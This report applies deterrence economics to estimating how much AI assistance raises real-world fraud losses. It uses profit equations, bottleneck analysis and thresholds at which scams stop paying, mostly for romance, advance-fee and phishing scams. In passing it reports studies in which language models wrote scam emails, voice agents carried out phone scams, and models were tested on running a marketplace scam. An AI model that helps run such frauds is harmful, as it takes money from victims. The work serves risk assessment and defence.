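# Using deterrence economics to estimate how much AI assistance increases real-world fraud

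## What it means for AI to increase fraud

Fraud is deliberately deceiving a person or an organisation to take their money or property. Much of the work is writing and talking, such as composing a message, answering a doubtful victim or keeping up a false identity for weeks. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do both well. The economics of crime, which studies how offenders respond to gains, costs and risks, offers a way to estimate how much extra fraud these models cause.

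The evidence that models have the relevant abilities is strong. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether models will run a scam on an online marketplace, cites a large literature in which models wrote convincing scam emails, and describes voice agents that carried out common phone scams from start to finish. Nobody can convert those findings directly into a sum of money, because a persuasive email may replace one that a human would have written just as well, or may end up in a spam folder. Offenders' interest in AI is not much of a guide either. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) searched Dread, an underground forum, for AI vocabulary and found 1.4 mentions a month in the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 29.1 a month in the three years after. That increase could have accompanied a large rise in fraud, a small one, or none.

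### Three quantities

People use the phrase "AI-enabled fraud" for three different amounts, and an invented example shows how much they can differ. Suppose a group of scammers would have defrauded ten people of $1,000 each over a year without AI. Instead, the group uses a chatbot for all its messages and defrauds twelve. In eight of the twelve cases, the chatbot saved real work by keeping up a long exchange that a member of the group would otherwise have typed. In the other four, it reworded a stock email that would have worked anyway.

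The scammers used AI in all twelve frauds, worth $12,000 in total. AI made eight of them, worth $8,000, easier to commit. But the group would have taken $10,000 without AI, so AI increased fraud by only $2,000.

Nobody could pick out the two extra victims, because all twelve frauds involved a chatbot. The $2,000 is the difference between what was lost and what would have been lost without the chatbot, which no police file records. Official statistics measure the first amount, at best. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, labels a complaint "AI Related" if the information in it refers to AI. In 2025, 22,364 complaints, with losses of $893 million, had that label. Even as a measure of AI use, this count could be too high or too low, because it includes victims who wrongly suspect a cloned voice and misses those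 who never noticed a chatbot, of whom the FBI thinks there are many.

The hours that the chatbot saves increase losses only if the group spends them on more attempts (an attempt being one approach to one potential victim) or on better ones. One group can also gain at another's expense. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), which examines discussion on cybercrime forums, reports speculation among offenders that the growing volume of fraud is using up the supply of new victims. If the offenders are right, adding up each group's gains would overstate the increase for society as a whole.

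This report is concerned with the money that offenders take from victims, which is only part of the total cost of fraud. The Home Office study *Economic and social cost of fraud 2023 to 2024* (Cornwell and Watkins, 2026) puts the cost of fraud against individuals and businesses in England and Wales at £14.4 billion for the year to March 2024. That total includes £5.0 billion for prevention and £1.4 billion for investigation and other responses. If a bank buys software to detect forged voices, the total rises even if offenders steal no more than before.

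### Baseline and uplift

In the example, the $10,000 is the baseline, which is the fraud that would occur without the AI system but with all other tools still available. The $2,000 is the AI uplift, which is the difference between the outcome when people have AI and the outcome when the same people work without it. This group must include anyone who would not have attempted fraud without AI. Their baseline is zero, so everything they steal is uplift.

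The idea entered the debate on AI misuse largely under the name "marginal risk". In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much danger models with freely downloadable weights add beyond that from closed models or older technology such as web search. Their method requires an analyst to first establish how much misuse already occurs and what defences already exist. Email filters, for instance, can catch a deceptive message whether a person or a machine wrote it. They checked seven studies of misuse against this standard and found six incomplete, including the one on scam emails tailored to their recipients.

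Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express uplift as a ratio:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

The people without AI keep their search engines and other ordinary tools, because taking those away would make the model look more useful than it is. In the example, U is 12/10, or 1.2. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has enabled someone to do something they could not do before.

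A ratio is useful for comparing tasks, but it can mislead about money. A fivefold uplift in a fraud that takes $1 million a year adds $4 million. An uplift of 1.05 on a baseline of $8.6 billion, roughly what complainants told the FBI they had lost to investment fraud in 2025, would add $430 million. Vaccaro and colleagues, in discussing how large a study should be, give a fivefold effect as an example of the smallest effect of concern. That threshold may suit a model that could help someone build a weapon, but a fraud study designed to detect only effects that large would miss most of the increases that matter.

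The measured increase also depends on the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI, which is the right baseline for measuring what AI as a whole has contributed. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs a different baseline, because offenders already have older models, including ones they can download and run themselves. A new model could show a large uplift over little or no AI use but almost none over the older models. The paper also divides uplift into three kinds: volume uplift (more attempts), efficacy uplift (a higher success rate per attempt), and target uplift (the ability to reach richer or better-defended victims).

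*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. For example, a chatbot could make a skilled con artist's messages blander and less successful. Most AI researchers use "uplift" for a change in what people are able to do, but here it means a change in how much victims lose. Much of the difficulty lies in estimating the change in losses from the change in ability.

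### Stages and types of fraud

A typical fraud has six stages. In preparation, the offender chooses a method and obtains the accounts, phone numbers or websites they need. The second stage is finding targets, and the third is building a false identity, such as a dating profile or a copy of a company's website. The fourth is the conversation with the victim, which may be a single email or months of daily messages. At the payment stage, the victim sends money. The last stage is cash-out, in which the offender turns the payment into money that is safe to use, often through mule accounts. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) defines these as bank accounts that attackers use to receive, move or withdraw stolen funds.

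*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, uses a slightly different sequence: planning, reconnaissance, falsification, engagement, evasion and scaling. These are the points at which a criminal might want information from a chatbot. The sequence has no separate stage for payment or cash-out. An estimate of losses needs both, because a victim loses nothing if the bank stops the transfer, and obtaining a payment is not worth the offender's effort if they cannot collect it.

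Five types of fraud recur in the research. Phishing is an attempt to obtain passwords or financial details through unsolicited emails, texts or calls that appear to come from a legitimate company. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular recipient. Offenders often use it to set up another fraud, such as business email compromise, in which they break into or imitate the account of an executive or supplier and get an employee to wire money.

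In a romance scam, the offender feigns a relationship and then asks for financial help. Investment scams can begin the same way. According to the FBI, the cryptocurrency version usually starts with a text message, an advertisement or a contact on social media or a dating app, and quickly moves to a messaging service. The victim pays into a fake trading platform that displays invented profits, and the scammers encourage further payments. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees, and then disappear. These long conversations take a lot of work, which criminal organisations in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to do.

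In an advance-fee scam, the victim pays up front for something more valuable that never arrives. In the marketplace variant that *I Do Intend to Deliver* tests, the buyer only has to pay for delivery. The sums per victim are small, so the fraud is profitable only if each conversation costs very little, and a conversation held by an AI system still has computing costs. Business email compromise instead involves a few carefully researched attempts to obtain large payments. A model that cuts the cost of a message by a few cents could matter a good deal to the delivery-fee scammer but hardly at all to someone seeking a company's wire transfer.

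### Fraud as a paid activity

The economics of crime assumes that people offend more when crime pays better, and less when it costs more or carries a greater risk of punishment. Gary Becker, an economist, gave this idea its standard mathematical form in 1968. Offenders don't have to calculate carefully for the theory to hold, as long as enough of them respond to incentives to change the total amount of crime. If a model does half the typing in a romance scam, each attempt becomes more profitable, so existing scammers may make more attempts and some newcomers may start. If the police catch more scammers, scamming becomes less attractive and the number of attempts may fall, an effect called deterrence.

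Friction limits fraud, as punishment does. Friction is any obstacle that adds time, money, skill or uncertainty to an offence without punishing anyone, such as having to write fluently in the victim's language or a bank's delay on a suspicious transfer. AI removes the language obstacle. Jagtiani and colleagues point out that it has also made deepfakes (forged voices and video) much cheaper to produce, while faster payment systems have removed delays that used to give staff time to check a request. Jagtiani and colleagues propose that banks restore some of the delay for risky payments. Whether losses rise or fall then depends on which obstacles had been stopping offenders.

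### Why capability tests are not enough

Developers commonly test for misuse by checking whether a model can and will perform a harmful task. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that this covers only part of a risk assessment, which must identify a hazard and estimate how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard. It also helps a little in estimating frequency, since offenders are more likely to use a tool that works reliably, but it does not establish how many will adopt the tool or what harm will follow.

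Lukošiūtė and Swanda assess adoption by whether a tool cuts costs, allows operation on a much larger scale, demands little skill and helps to get past defences. They assess harm by who takes up the tool, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it enables people who could not have attacked before. They applied these criteria to chatbots as assistants to computer hackers, using 100 realistic technical questions and three leading models of 2024. The models agreed to help at least 90% of the time and correctly answered between a third and just over half of the questions. Despite these scores, they rated the risk as moderate because the help mostly sped up known techniques for people who already had the skills.

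Writing phishing emails by machine seemed to meet all of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's conditions for adoption, yet the FBI recorded no notable rise in phishing reports in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released. Writing the email may never have been what limited phishing. Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill, since some scammers may prefer an implausible email that only the most gullible will answer. Or adoption may simply have been slow, which Lukošiūtė and Swanda also consider possible. Their figures stop in 2024 and models have improved enormously since, so the lack of a rise is weak evidence about fraud today. More recent forum evidence is mixed. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* finds lively discussion of AI among romance scammers and judges some of the tools potentially useful for fraud, though not necessarily transformative.

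Capability tests usually lack a baseline as well. Red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to produce harmful output, tends to end once the harmful text appears. Vaccaro and colleagues object that such exercises rarely check what a motivated person could have done with a search engine.

The main opposing argument is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous, so broad testing is needed as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that any framework, including theirs, will miss things, but reply that researchers with limited time have to set priorities somehow. The early-warning argument has some merit, because a failed test can rule out a route to harm. For example, a model that cannot sustain a conversation will add nothing at the conversation stage of a scam. But a pass doesn't show how much the model would increase losses, if at all.

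To narrow that range, Lukošiūtė and Swanda want evaluations to include baselines and economic measures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes some of the way for cyberattacks, but relies on experts to judge how a model's test scores translate into uplift. Deterrence economics can replace some of that judgement with measurements of how offenders have responded to changes in profit, risk and friction. The estimate then goes as follows:

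1. Choose a type of fraud and a baseline.
2. Write the offender's decision as an equation.
3. Find the stage that limits how much of this fraud takes place.
4. Measure how AI, with its safeguards, changes the cost and success of an attempt.
5. Estimate how strongly offenders respond to profit, the risk of being caught and friction.
6. Combine the numbers into a range for the extra losses.
7. Check the range against recorded fraud.
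8. Design studies to supply the numbers that are still missing.

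## The fraudster's decision written as an equation

Economists treat the decision to commit a crime much like the decision to take a job. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. Utility is the value a person puts on an outcome, and expected utility is the average utility of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. On this view, offenders can have the same basic motives as everyone else and break the law because their benefits and costs differ.

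Suppose that an offence brings in an income Y. With probability d, the authorities catch and punish the offender, who suffers a penalty worth F in money. The expected utility of the offence is then

$$(1-d)\,u(Y) + d\,u(Y-F)$$

where u is the utility of a sum of money. If d or F rises, this total falls and some offences stop being worthwhile. A rise in legal wages also reduces crime, because it makes the alternative more attractive.

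Ehrlich (1973), in *Participation in Illegitimate Activities*, extended the model to people who divide their time between legal and illegal work. A later summary in *On the Relation between Education and Crime* (Ehrlich, 1975) predicts that people will be more willing to enter an illegal activity, and will spend more time on it, the more it pays relative to legal work and the greater their risk of unemployment. *Crime, Punishment, and the Market for Offenses* (Ehrlich, 1996) reduces the offender's calculation to the expected payoff minus direct costs, the wage given up, and the probability of conviction times the penalty. This version assumes that offenders are risk neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of $200 the same as a certain $100. Under that assumption, u(Y) equals Y, and the formula above simplifies to Y − dF.

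### The profit from one attempt

A fraudster's payoff depends on several people besides the fraudster. The victim has to agree to pay, the bank has to let the payment through, and the people who handle the cash-out take a share. Splitting the payoff accordingly gives the expected profit per attempt:

$$\pi = s(1-b)rL - c - dF$$

The figures in the last column are invented, for a romance scam.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
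|---|---|---|
| s | Chance that the victim agrees to pay | 2% |
| b | Chance that the payment is stopped | 25% |
| r | Share the offender keeps after cash-out | 50% |
| L | Sum the victim sends | $10,000 |
| c | Cost of the attempt: time at the offender's alternative wage, plus tools | $50 (3 hours at $15, plus $5) |
| d | Detection probability | 1 in 5,000 |
| F | Penalty in money terms | $50,000 |

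Expected revenue is 0.02 × 0.75 × 0.5 × $10,000, or $75. The attempt costs $50 and the expected penalty is $10, which leaves an expected profit of $15.

The equation separates b and d because they have different consequences. A bank that blocks a transfer costs the scammer one payment but leaves them free to try someone else, whereas an arrest can put them in prison for years. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the earnings the prisoner forgoes to the value they place on their lost freedom. Ehrlich also counts the legal income they later lose because of a criminal record. F is therefore larger for a scammer with good job prospects than for one with none, even if both get the same sentence.

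Since c already includes the wage the scammer gives up, fraud beats other work whenever π is above zero. The same condition can be stated as hourly earnings. If an attempt takes h hours and k dollars' worth of tools, and legal work pays w an hour, fraud is the better-paid option when

$$\frac{s(1-b)rL - k - dF}{h} > w$$

In the example, the scammer makes ($75 − $5 − $10)/3, or $20 an hour, against a wage of $15.

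Most people would not defraud anyone for an extra $5 an hour. Ehrlich allows for this by giving each person a threshold, the net return they would need to overcome their distaste for crime. Suppose a chatbot cuts the scammer's time from three hours to one, at no extra cost. Fraud now pays $60 an hour, and someone who would commit fraud only for $30 above their wage has a reason to start.

The choice is usually how to divide time between crime and legal work. According to *Crime and Work*, a review of research on the two, researchers used to regard them as mutually exclusive. Yet Ehrlich had already concluded that many offenders, especially cautious ones, would do some of each as a kind of insurance. The relevant wage is therefore what the person could earn legally in the next hour. An office worker who has no way to earn money in the evening has a low alternative wage at 9 p.m., whatever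 their salary.

### From one attempt to total losses

The profit equation describes the offender's incentive. Victims' total losses over a year are a separate product:

$$\text{losses} = n \times a \times s \times (1-b) \times L$$

where n is the number of offenders and a is the average number of attempts each one makes. The share r does not appear, because a victim who sends $10,000 loses all of it, however much the money launderers take. Nor do c, d and F. They affect losses only by changing how many people commit fraud and how often they try.

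If the subscript 1 marks the world with the AI system and 0 marks the baseline, the uplift ratio U is the product of the ratios of the five factors:

$$U = \frac{n_1}{n_0} \times \frac{a_1}{a_0} \times \frac{s_1}{s_0} \times \frac{1-b_1}{1-b_0} \times \frac{L_1}{L_0}$$

The product of the first two ratios is volume uplift. The ratio for s is efficacy uplift, and target uplift appears mainly in L. Suppose AI brings in 10% more offenders, each offender makes 50% more attempts, and each attempt is 20% more likely to persuade the victim. Banks respond with tighter checks, so the share of payments that get through falls by 10%, and the average payment stays the same. Then U is 1.1 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.9, or about 1.78. On a baseline of $100 million, AI adds about $78 million. A researcher who measured only the improvement in persuasion would estimate an increase of $20 million.

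The ratios have to be measured as they stand after offenders, victims and banks have adjusted, because a change in one ratio can change the others. Ehrlich notes that offenders tend to choose the most lucrative targets first, so additional offences bring in less as more offenders enter the same area. Newcomers who rely on a chatbot may also be worse at fraud than existing fraudsters. In both cases, a rise in n would lower the average s or L.

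### What AI can change

AI most directly lowers c by doing hours of writing and translation for the scammer, who still has to pay for computing. It can also raise s if its messages are more convincing than the scammer's own.

AI could affect L by making it easier to tailor scams to each victim. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into one valuable target and using a generic attack on millions of people, because tailoring took human labour. They expect language models to make tailored attacks possible on a mass scale. Their case studies concern hacking, but they see the same divide between spear phishing and mass phishing. If a model can research each recipient for a few cents, a mass scammer can ask each one for a sum that fits their circumstances.

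It is unclear whether AI raises or lowers b and d. A cloned voice may get a payment past a suspicious bank clerk, but banks also use AI to spot fraud. A chatbot can hide phrasing that would give a scammer away, but automation also leaves traces. The share r depends largely on the price of mule accounts, which a better chatbot does little to lower. F depends on the sentence, which courts and legislators determine.

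The profit equation leaves out one-time costs, such as building a fake trading platform. Carlini and colleagues include them in a simple formula, in which the value of an attack is the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. When development costs are high, only large pools of victims are worth attacking. Cheaper development could therefore lead scammers to target people they used to ignore, such as speakers of less common languages.

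### Why a fall in cost says little by itself

Suppose an attempt brings in 1.00 on average, after subtracting stopped payments, cash-out costs and the expected penalty, and AI cuts the cost of an attempt by 90%. If an attempt used to cost 0.10, profit rises by 10%, from 0.90 to 0.99. If it used to cost 0.95, profit rises to about 18 times its previous level, from 0.05 to 0.905.

| Cost before | Profit before | Profit after a 90% cut in cost | Change in profit |
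|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | × 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.95 | × 1.9 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 | × 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.905 | × 18.1 |
| 1.20 | −0.20 | 0.88 | Loss becomes profit |

In general, if cost is a share k of revenue and AI cuts it by a fraction x, profit is multiplied by

$$1 + \frac{xk}{1-k}$$

As k approaches 1, the multiplier grows without limit. A researcher who finds that a chatbot cuts the cost of a scam conversation by 90% has measured x, but x alone doesn't determine which row of the table applies. The last row is probably the most worrying, because it describes a fraud that nobody bothered to commit before.

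The margin also determines how much an AI system's mistakes matter. Carlini and colleagues argue that unreliability is not much of a handicap for criminals, because if model errors make 10% of attacks fail, the attacker loses only 10% of the value. That is true of revenue, but if a scammer spends 0.95 to bring in 1, losing 10% of revenue turns a profit of 0.05 into a loss of 0.05. The argument is much stronger if the same model has already cut the cost to 0.095, since the scammer then still makes 0.805.

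In a footnote, Becker gives a reason to expect thin margins in fraud. If fraud is a competitive industry, victims' losses should roughly equal the value of the offenders' time, including time they expect to spend in prison, plus their capital and a reward for bearing risk. Otherwise more people would join in. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026), which deals with groups that exploit online platforms through large numbers of fake accounts, argues that organised fraudsters must earn a high return, or they could run a legal business instead. Both claims can be true, because a group can double the money it spends and still have little left after allowing for the risk of prison and the legal income it gave up. An estimate based only on a gang's accounts would therefore overstate the margin and understate the effect of cheaper attempts.

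Competition would also make an 18-fold rise in profit unlikely to last. It would attract newcomers, who would use up the easiest victims and provoke tighter checks until profits fell again. The rise in profit measures the initial incentive to commit more fraud. The number of extra attempts depends on the elasticity of offending, which must be estimated from data.

### Who decides, and what they know

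Doubling the detection probability changes the term dF as much as doubling the penalty does, but offenders do not seem to respond equally to the two. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the number of offences usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. In his framework, this implies that offenders like risk, because a small chance of a long sentence deters a person who likes risk less than a larger chance of a proportionately shorter one.

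Impatience could produce the same pattern. *The Optimal Deterrence of Crime* (2019), a study of drunk drivers, argues that doubling a prison term may not make it seem twice as bad to an offender, because people tend to give much less weight to costs that are not immediate (hyperbolic discounting). If so, the tenth year of a sentence deters far less than the first. For fraud, either explanation is a reason to keep d and F separate and not to assume that a long sentence makes up for a tiny chance of arrest.

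Offenders act on their beliefs about d, which can be far from the truth, so Ehrlich uses a subjective probability of capture. If the romance scammer in the example believed the risk was 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 5,000, the expected penalty would be $100 and the scam would not seem worthwhile. Beliefs about s matter in the same way. Someone who has heard that chatbots make fraud easy may start sending messages even if the chatbot doesn't improve their chances, so AI's reputation alone could increase attempts, at least for a while.

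The entry condition does not apply to trafficking victims in scam compounds, because they are not comparing hourly earnings with a legal wage. *I Do Intend to Deliver* cites a UN estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of these victims. The equation can still describe the people who run a compound, but c is then what they spend on obtaining, housing and guarding workers, and d is their own risk of arrest. Prosecuting the workers would do little to deter the managers if they could easily traffic replacements. Forced labour may also cost so little that a chatbot saves a compound less per conversation than it saves a scammer who could be earning a decent wage.

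Even where everyone has joined willingly, a group's decision differs from an individual's. A group's manager can respond to higher profits by hiring, so the number of offenders can rise without anyone new deciding to set up a fraud. But according to *Combating Organized Platform Abuse*, every additional cash-out account requires a separate outlay, with no discount for size, and controlling thousands of fake accounts requires automation, which makes them behave suspiciously alike. An estimate that holds b and d constant while a group multiplies its attempts could therefore be much too high. Groups can also pay for protection. Ehrlich notes that offenders reduce their risk by covering their tracks, bribing officials and hiring lawyers, and that those who commit more crime have more reason to do so. Professionals are thus probably underrepresented in arrest statistics, and a value of d based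 on arrests may fit amateurs better.

### Do fraudsters really calculate?

Many people break the law on impulse or with little idea of the odds. Becker anticipated this objection to his approach and denied that it requires "perfect knowledge, lightning-fast calculation, or any of the other caricatures of economic theory".

Ehrlich's stronger reply is that total fraud can respond strongly to incentives even if no established fraudster does. People outside the market have different profit thresholds for joining, so a rise in profit will draw some of them in, and a fall will drive out some of those who were barely above their threshold.

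Fraudsters also don't have to calculate the equation for it to describe their behaviour. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, simulate attackers and defenders who compare themselves with someone else and tend to copy whoever is doing better. When imitation depends only weakly on success, behaviour drifts more or less at random. When it depends strongly on success, profitable strategies spread much as they would among people who calculate carefully. Scammers who swap tips on a forum could behave like this.

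A harder objection is that some offenders need a certain income to live on. MacLeod and Rivera extend the Becker–Ehrlich model to include economic necessity, and show that it can produce a "backward-bending" supply of labour, in which people work more when each hour pays less. Someone who lives off crime might therefore respond to a lower return by committing more offences. By the same logic, a scammer whose chatbot doubled the takings from each attempt might make fewer attempts. Ehrlich accepts that such effects can make an individual's response ambiguous, but expects them to disappear in the market as a whole, because people on the verge of entering crime do not yet depend on it for income. His argument is persuasive when entry is easy, but less so for a fraud that requires rare skills or contacts, where the same few people make most of the attempts.

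The evidence supports the direction of the theory's predictions. Ehrlich describes a large body of studies, across many places and types of crime, in which both penalties and legal opportunities reduce offending. He also cites Viscusi's *Market Incentives for Criminal Behavior* (1986), which corroborates this by comparing the returns from crimes that carry different risks of punishment. But he warns that estimates of the size of the effect vary, and MacLeod and Rivera likewise find that responsiveness to deterrence differs considerably with context. Little of this research is about online fraud. The theory may suit fraud better than assault, since a scam that takes weeks of preparation and conversation gives the fraudster time to reconsider. These findings support using the equation to predict whether losses will rise or fall, but not estimating the size of the change from research on crimes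 such as burglary.

### The point at which attacks stop paying

Several recent models of attackers and defenders produce a threshold beyond which a rational attacker gives up. The simplest is also from Bashir and colleagues. An attack on a defended target stops being profitable when

$$\text{chance of a successful defence} > 1 - \frac{\text{cost of the attack}}{\text{benefit if it succeeds}}$$

Setting π to zero in the fraud equation gives the same result, with an allowance for punishment:

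$$b^* = 1 - \frac{c + dF}{srL}$$

Here b* is the share of payments that banks would have to stop to make the fraud unprofitable. For the romance scam, srL is $100 and c + dF is $60, so b* is 40%. If a chatbot cuts the three hours of work to one, c + dF falls to $30 and b* rises to 70%.

Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, consider an attacker who can keep trying to break into the same system, with one prize to win. This resembles repeated attempts to trick a single company into a wire transfer. The attacker does not bother at all if the chance of success per attempt is at or below

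$$1 - e^{-\text{cost per attempt}/\text{gain}}$$

When an attempt costs a tenth of the prize, this threshold is about 9.5%. If the cost fell by 90%, the threshold would be about 1%, and many well-defended companies would become worth attacking. Ebel and Mitra also find that, at the original cost, the attacker makes the most attempts when each has a 24% chance of success, and makes fewer against weaker systems because fewer are needed. A company that improves weak defences could therefore see more attempts but lose less money, so the number of attempts is a poor measure of losses.

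*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models an attacker who searches for a weakness in an AI system while the defender tries to find it first. A successful attacker profits until the defender repairs the damage. The attacker gives up once the defender is fast enough, meaning that its rate of discovery multiplied by its rate of repair reaches a threshold. That threshold is proportional to the value of the attack and inversely proportional to the cost of searching, so if AI halves the attacker's search cost, the defender has to double the product of its two rates. In fraud, the counterpart of repair might be closing a mule account or taking down a fake shop. Majumdar and Chavan add that a defender may rationally stop short of the threshold, because reaching it can cost more than the additional losses it would prevent. A bank could make the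 same choice about fraud, particularly if its customers bear most of the losses.

All three thresholds are unlikely to be this sharp in practice, because they apply to a single attacker with known costs, and real scammers differ in their wages, skills and scruples. As banks stop more payments, some scammers will quit early and others will continue long after the average scammer quits.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to fraud itself. It models AI agents that pose as victims to waste scammers' time and get them to reveal their mule accounts. The scammer cannot tell at first whether a contact is real, and updates a guess as the conversation goes on. When agents make up about 30% of contacts, the scammer earns an average of 28 points per conversation, gaining an average of 53 from each real victim and losing an average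 of 32 to each agent. The overall average turns negative once agents make up between 55% and 60% of contacts. Satyam and colleagues caution that the exact figure depends on the payoffs they chose, and that they treat scammers as independent when real ones share information and accounts.

A further test cut the cost of conversations to an eighth, which raised the scammer's average payoff only from 29.3 to 40.1. The increase is small partly because the model assumes that talking to a real victim costs the scammer nothing, so the only saving was on time wasted with agents. A scammer who spends weeks courting each real victim would gain much more.

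When the cost of a conversation fell, each conversation became more profitable, but the campaign as a whole earned slightly less. The scammers persisted longer with the fake victims and revealed their mule accounts sooner, so they ran out of their 50 accounts after 543 conversations instead of 758. Multiplying conversations by average payoff gives a total of about 21,800 points, compared with 22,200 before the cost fell. The total fell because the scammers could not buy new accounts. Real scammers can, but they have to pay for each one, and a cheaper chatbot does not lower that price.

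## Finding the step that limits a fraud

In the scambaiting simulation, the scammers had only 50 mule accounts, so cheaper conversations did not increase their total takings. Real frauds have limiting steps too, and improving any other step adds little to losses.

Criminologists look for such steps by writing a crime script, which lists in order everything an offender must do to commit a crime and profit from it. Derek Cornish introduced the method in 1994. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) includes it among the techniques of environmental criminology, the study of how immediate circumstances make a crime easier or harder to commit. The six stages of fraud, from preparation to cash-out, are a rough script. To estimate losses, an analyst also needs to know what each stage uses up, such as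 working hours, bank accounts or willing victims, and how easily offenders can get more.

### How far output can rise

Suppose a group of scammers spends 60% of its working hours talking to victims and 40% on everything else, and a chatbot cuts the conversation time by 80%. A fraud that used to take 100 hours now takes 52, with 12 hours of conversation and 40 of other work, so the same people can complete at most 100/52, or about 1.92, times as many. If conversation took no time, they could complete 2.5 times as many.

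In general, if a step takes a share p of the labour and AI cuts that step by a fraction x, output is multiplied by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-px}$$

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. The result depends as much on p as on x. With the same chatbot, a group that spends 90% of its time on conversation could complete 3.6 times as many frauds, while one that spends 20% could complete only 1.2 times as many. Researchers can measure x in an experiment with a chatbot, but they need evidence about how offenders spend their time to estimate p.

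The formula assumes that the group can move the hours it saves to other steps and that nothing else runs out. Suppose the group had enough labour for 100 frauds a month and enough mule accounts for 120. The chatbot raises the labour limit to 192 but leaves the account limit at 120, so output rises by 20%, not 92%. In practice, the group could probably buy more accounts at a higher price. The higher price would reduce r, the share of each payment that the offender keeps, until further frauds were no longer worth committing.

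### DeepMind's search for bottlenecks

Google DeepMind has developed a method for finding the steps in a cyberattack where AI could matter most. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, and drew up seven typical attack chains. They compared this set to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation.

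The researchers then looked for the bottlenecks in each chain, meaning the stages where an attacker faces significant hurdles. They used detailed timelines of past attacks and experts' estimates of the relative cost of each phase. The next step is to test AI on these stages. The tests compare its speed with that of people using other tools, and measure how often it succeeds, how much skill the user still needs and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. The results go into a "cost differential score", which is meant to measure how much a model could lower the cost of attacks.

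A similar study of fraud could ask investigators to estimate the cost of each stage of a romance scam or a business email compromise. It would need a different selection of cases, though, because Rodriguez and colleagues gave priority to attacks that AI seemed likely to help with. That choice suits defence planning but would exaggerate AI's effect on fraud as a whole. Weighting each type of fraud by its losses would avoid this. Records of AI use also need careful interpretation, because offenders may use AI where it is convenient even if it makes little difference there.

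The limiting stage may not be the most expensive one. In the example above, conversation takes most of the hours, but once the group has a chatbot, it runs out of accounts first. An analyst therefore has to consider the supply of accounts and victims as well as the cost of labour.

### Time wasted on people who never pay

The case for labour as the limit comes from *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). Herley found that 51% of the advance-fee emails in one collection mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Naming Nigeria seems a poor choice, since many people associate the country with this scam.

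Herley argues that scammers send absurd emails to put off most of the people who would never pay at the start. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply begins a long exchange that takes up the scammer's time, and the worst outcome is a person who corresponds for weeks and then backs out. A more plausible email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but the scammer would lose more on the extra failures than they gained from the extra victims.

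Suppose that a fraction d of people would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each failure costs C, and each success brings a net gain of G. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

$$d > \frac{C}{G+C}$$

If 1% of people would pay, the scammer profits only when the net gain from a success (G) is more than 99 times the cost of a failure (C). When a conversation costs the same whether or not it succeeds, G + C is the amount the scammer receives from a victim. A scammer who receives $2,000 per victim and spends $50 per conversation therefore needs at least 2.5% of people to pay to break even. At $5 per conversation, the scammer needs only 0.25%.

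Scammers can do better by pursuing only the most promising people. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100 would pay, a success is worth nine times the cost of a failure, and the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy is to pursue 34% of the potential payers and 1.3% of everyone else. Herley does not consider how a chatbot would change these figures, but the same model can be used to calculate it. If conversation becomes 90% cheaper and victims pay the same amounts, a success is worth 99 times the cost of a failure, and the best strategy changes as follows.

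| Per 10,000 people | Original cost | Cost 90% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Potential payers pursued (of 100) | 34 | 82 |
| Other people pursued (of 9,900) | 129 | 1,802 |
| Total conversations | 163 | 1,884 |
| Conversations that end in payment | 21% | 4% |

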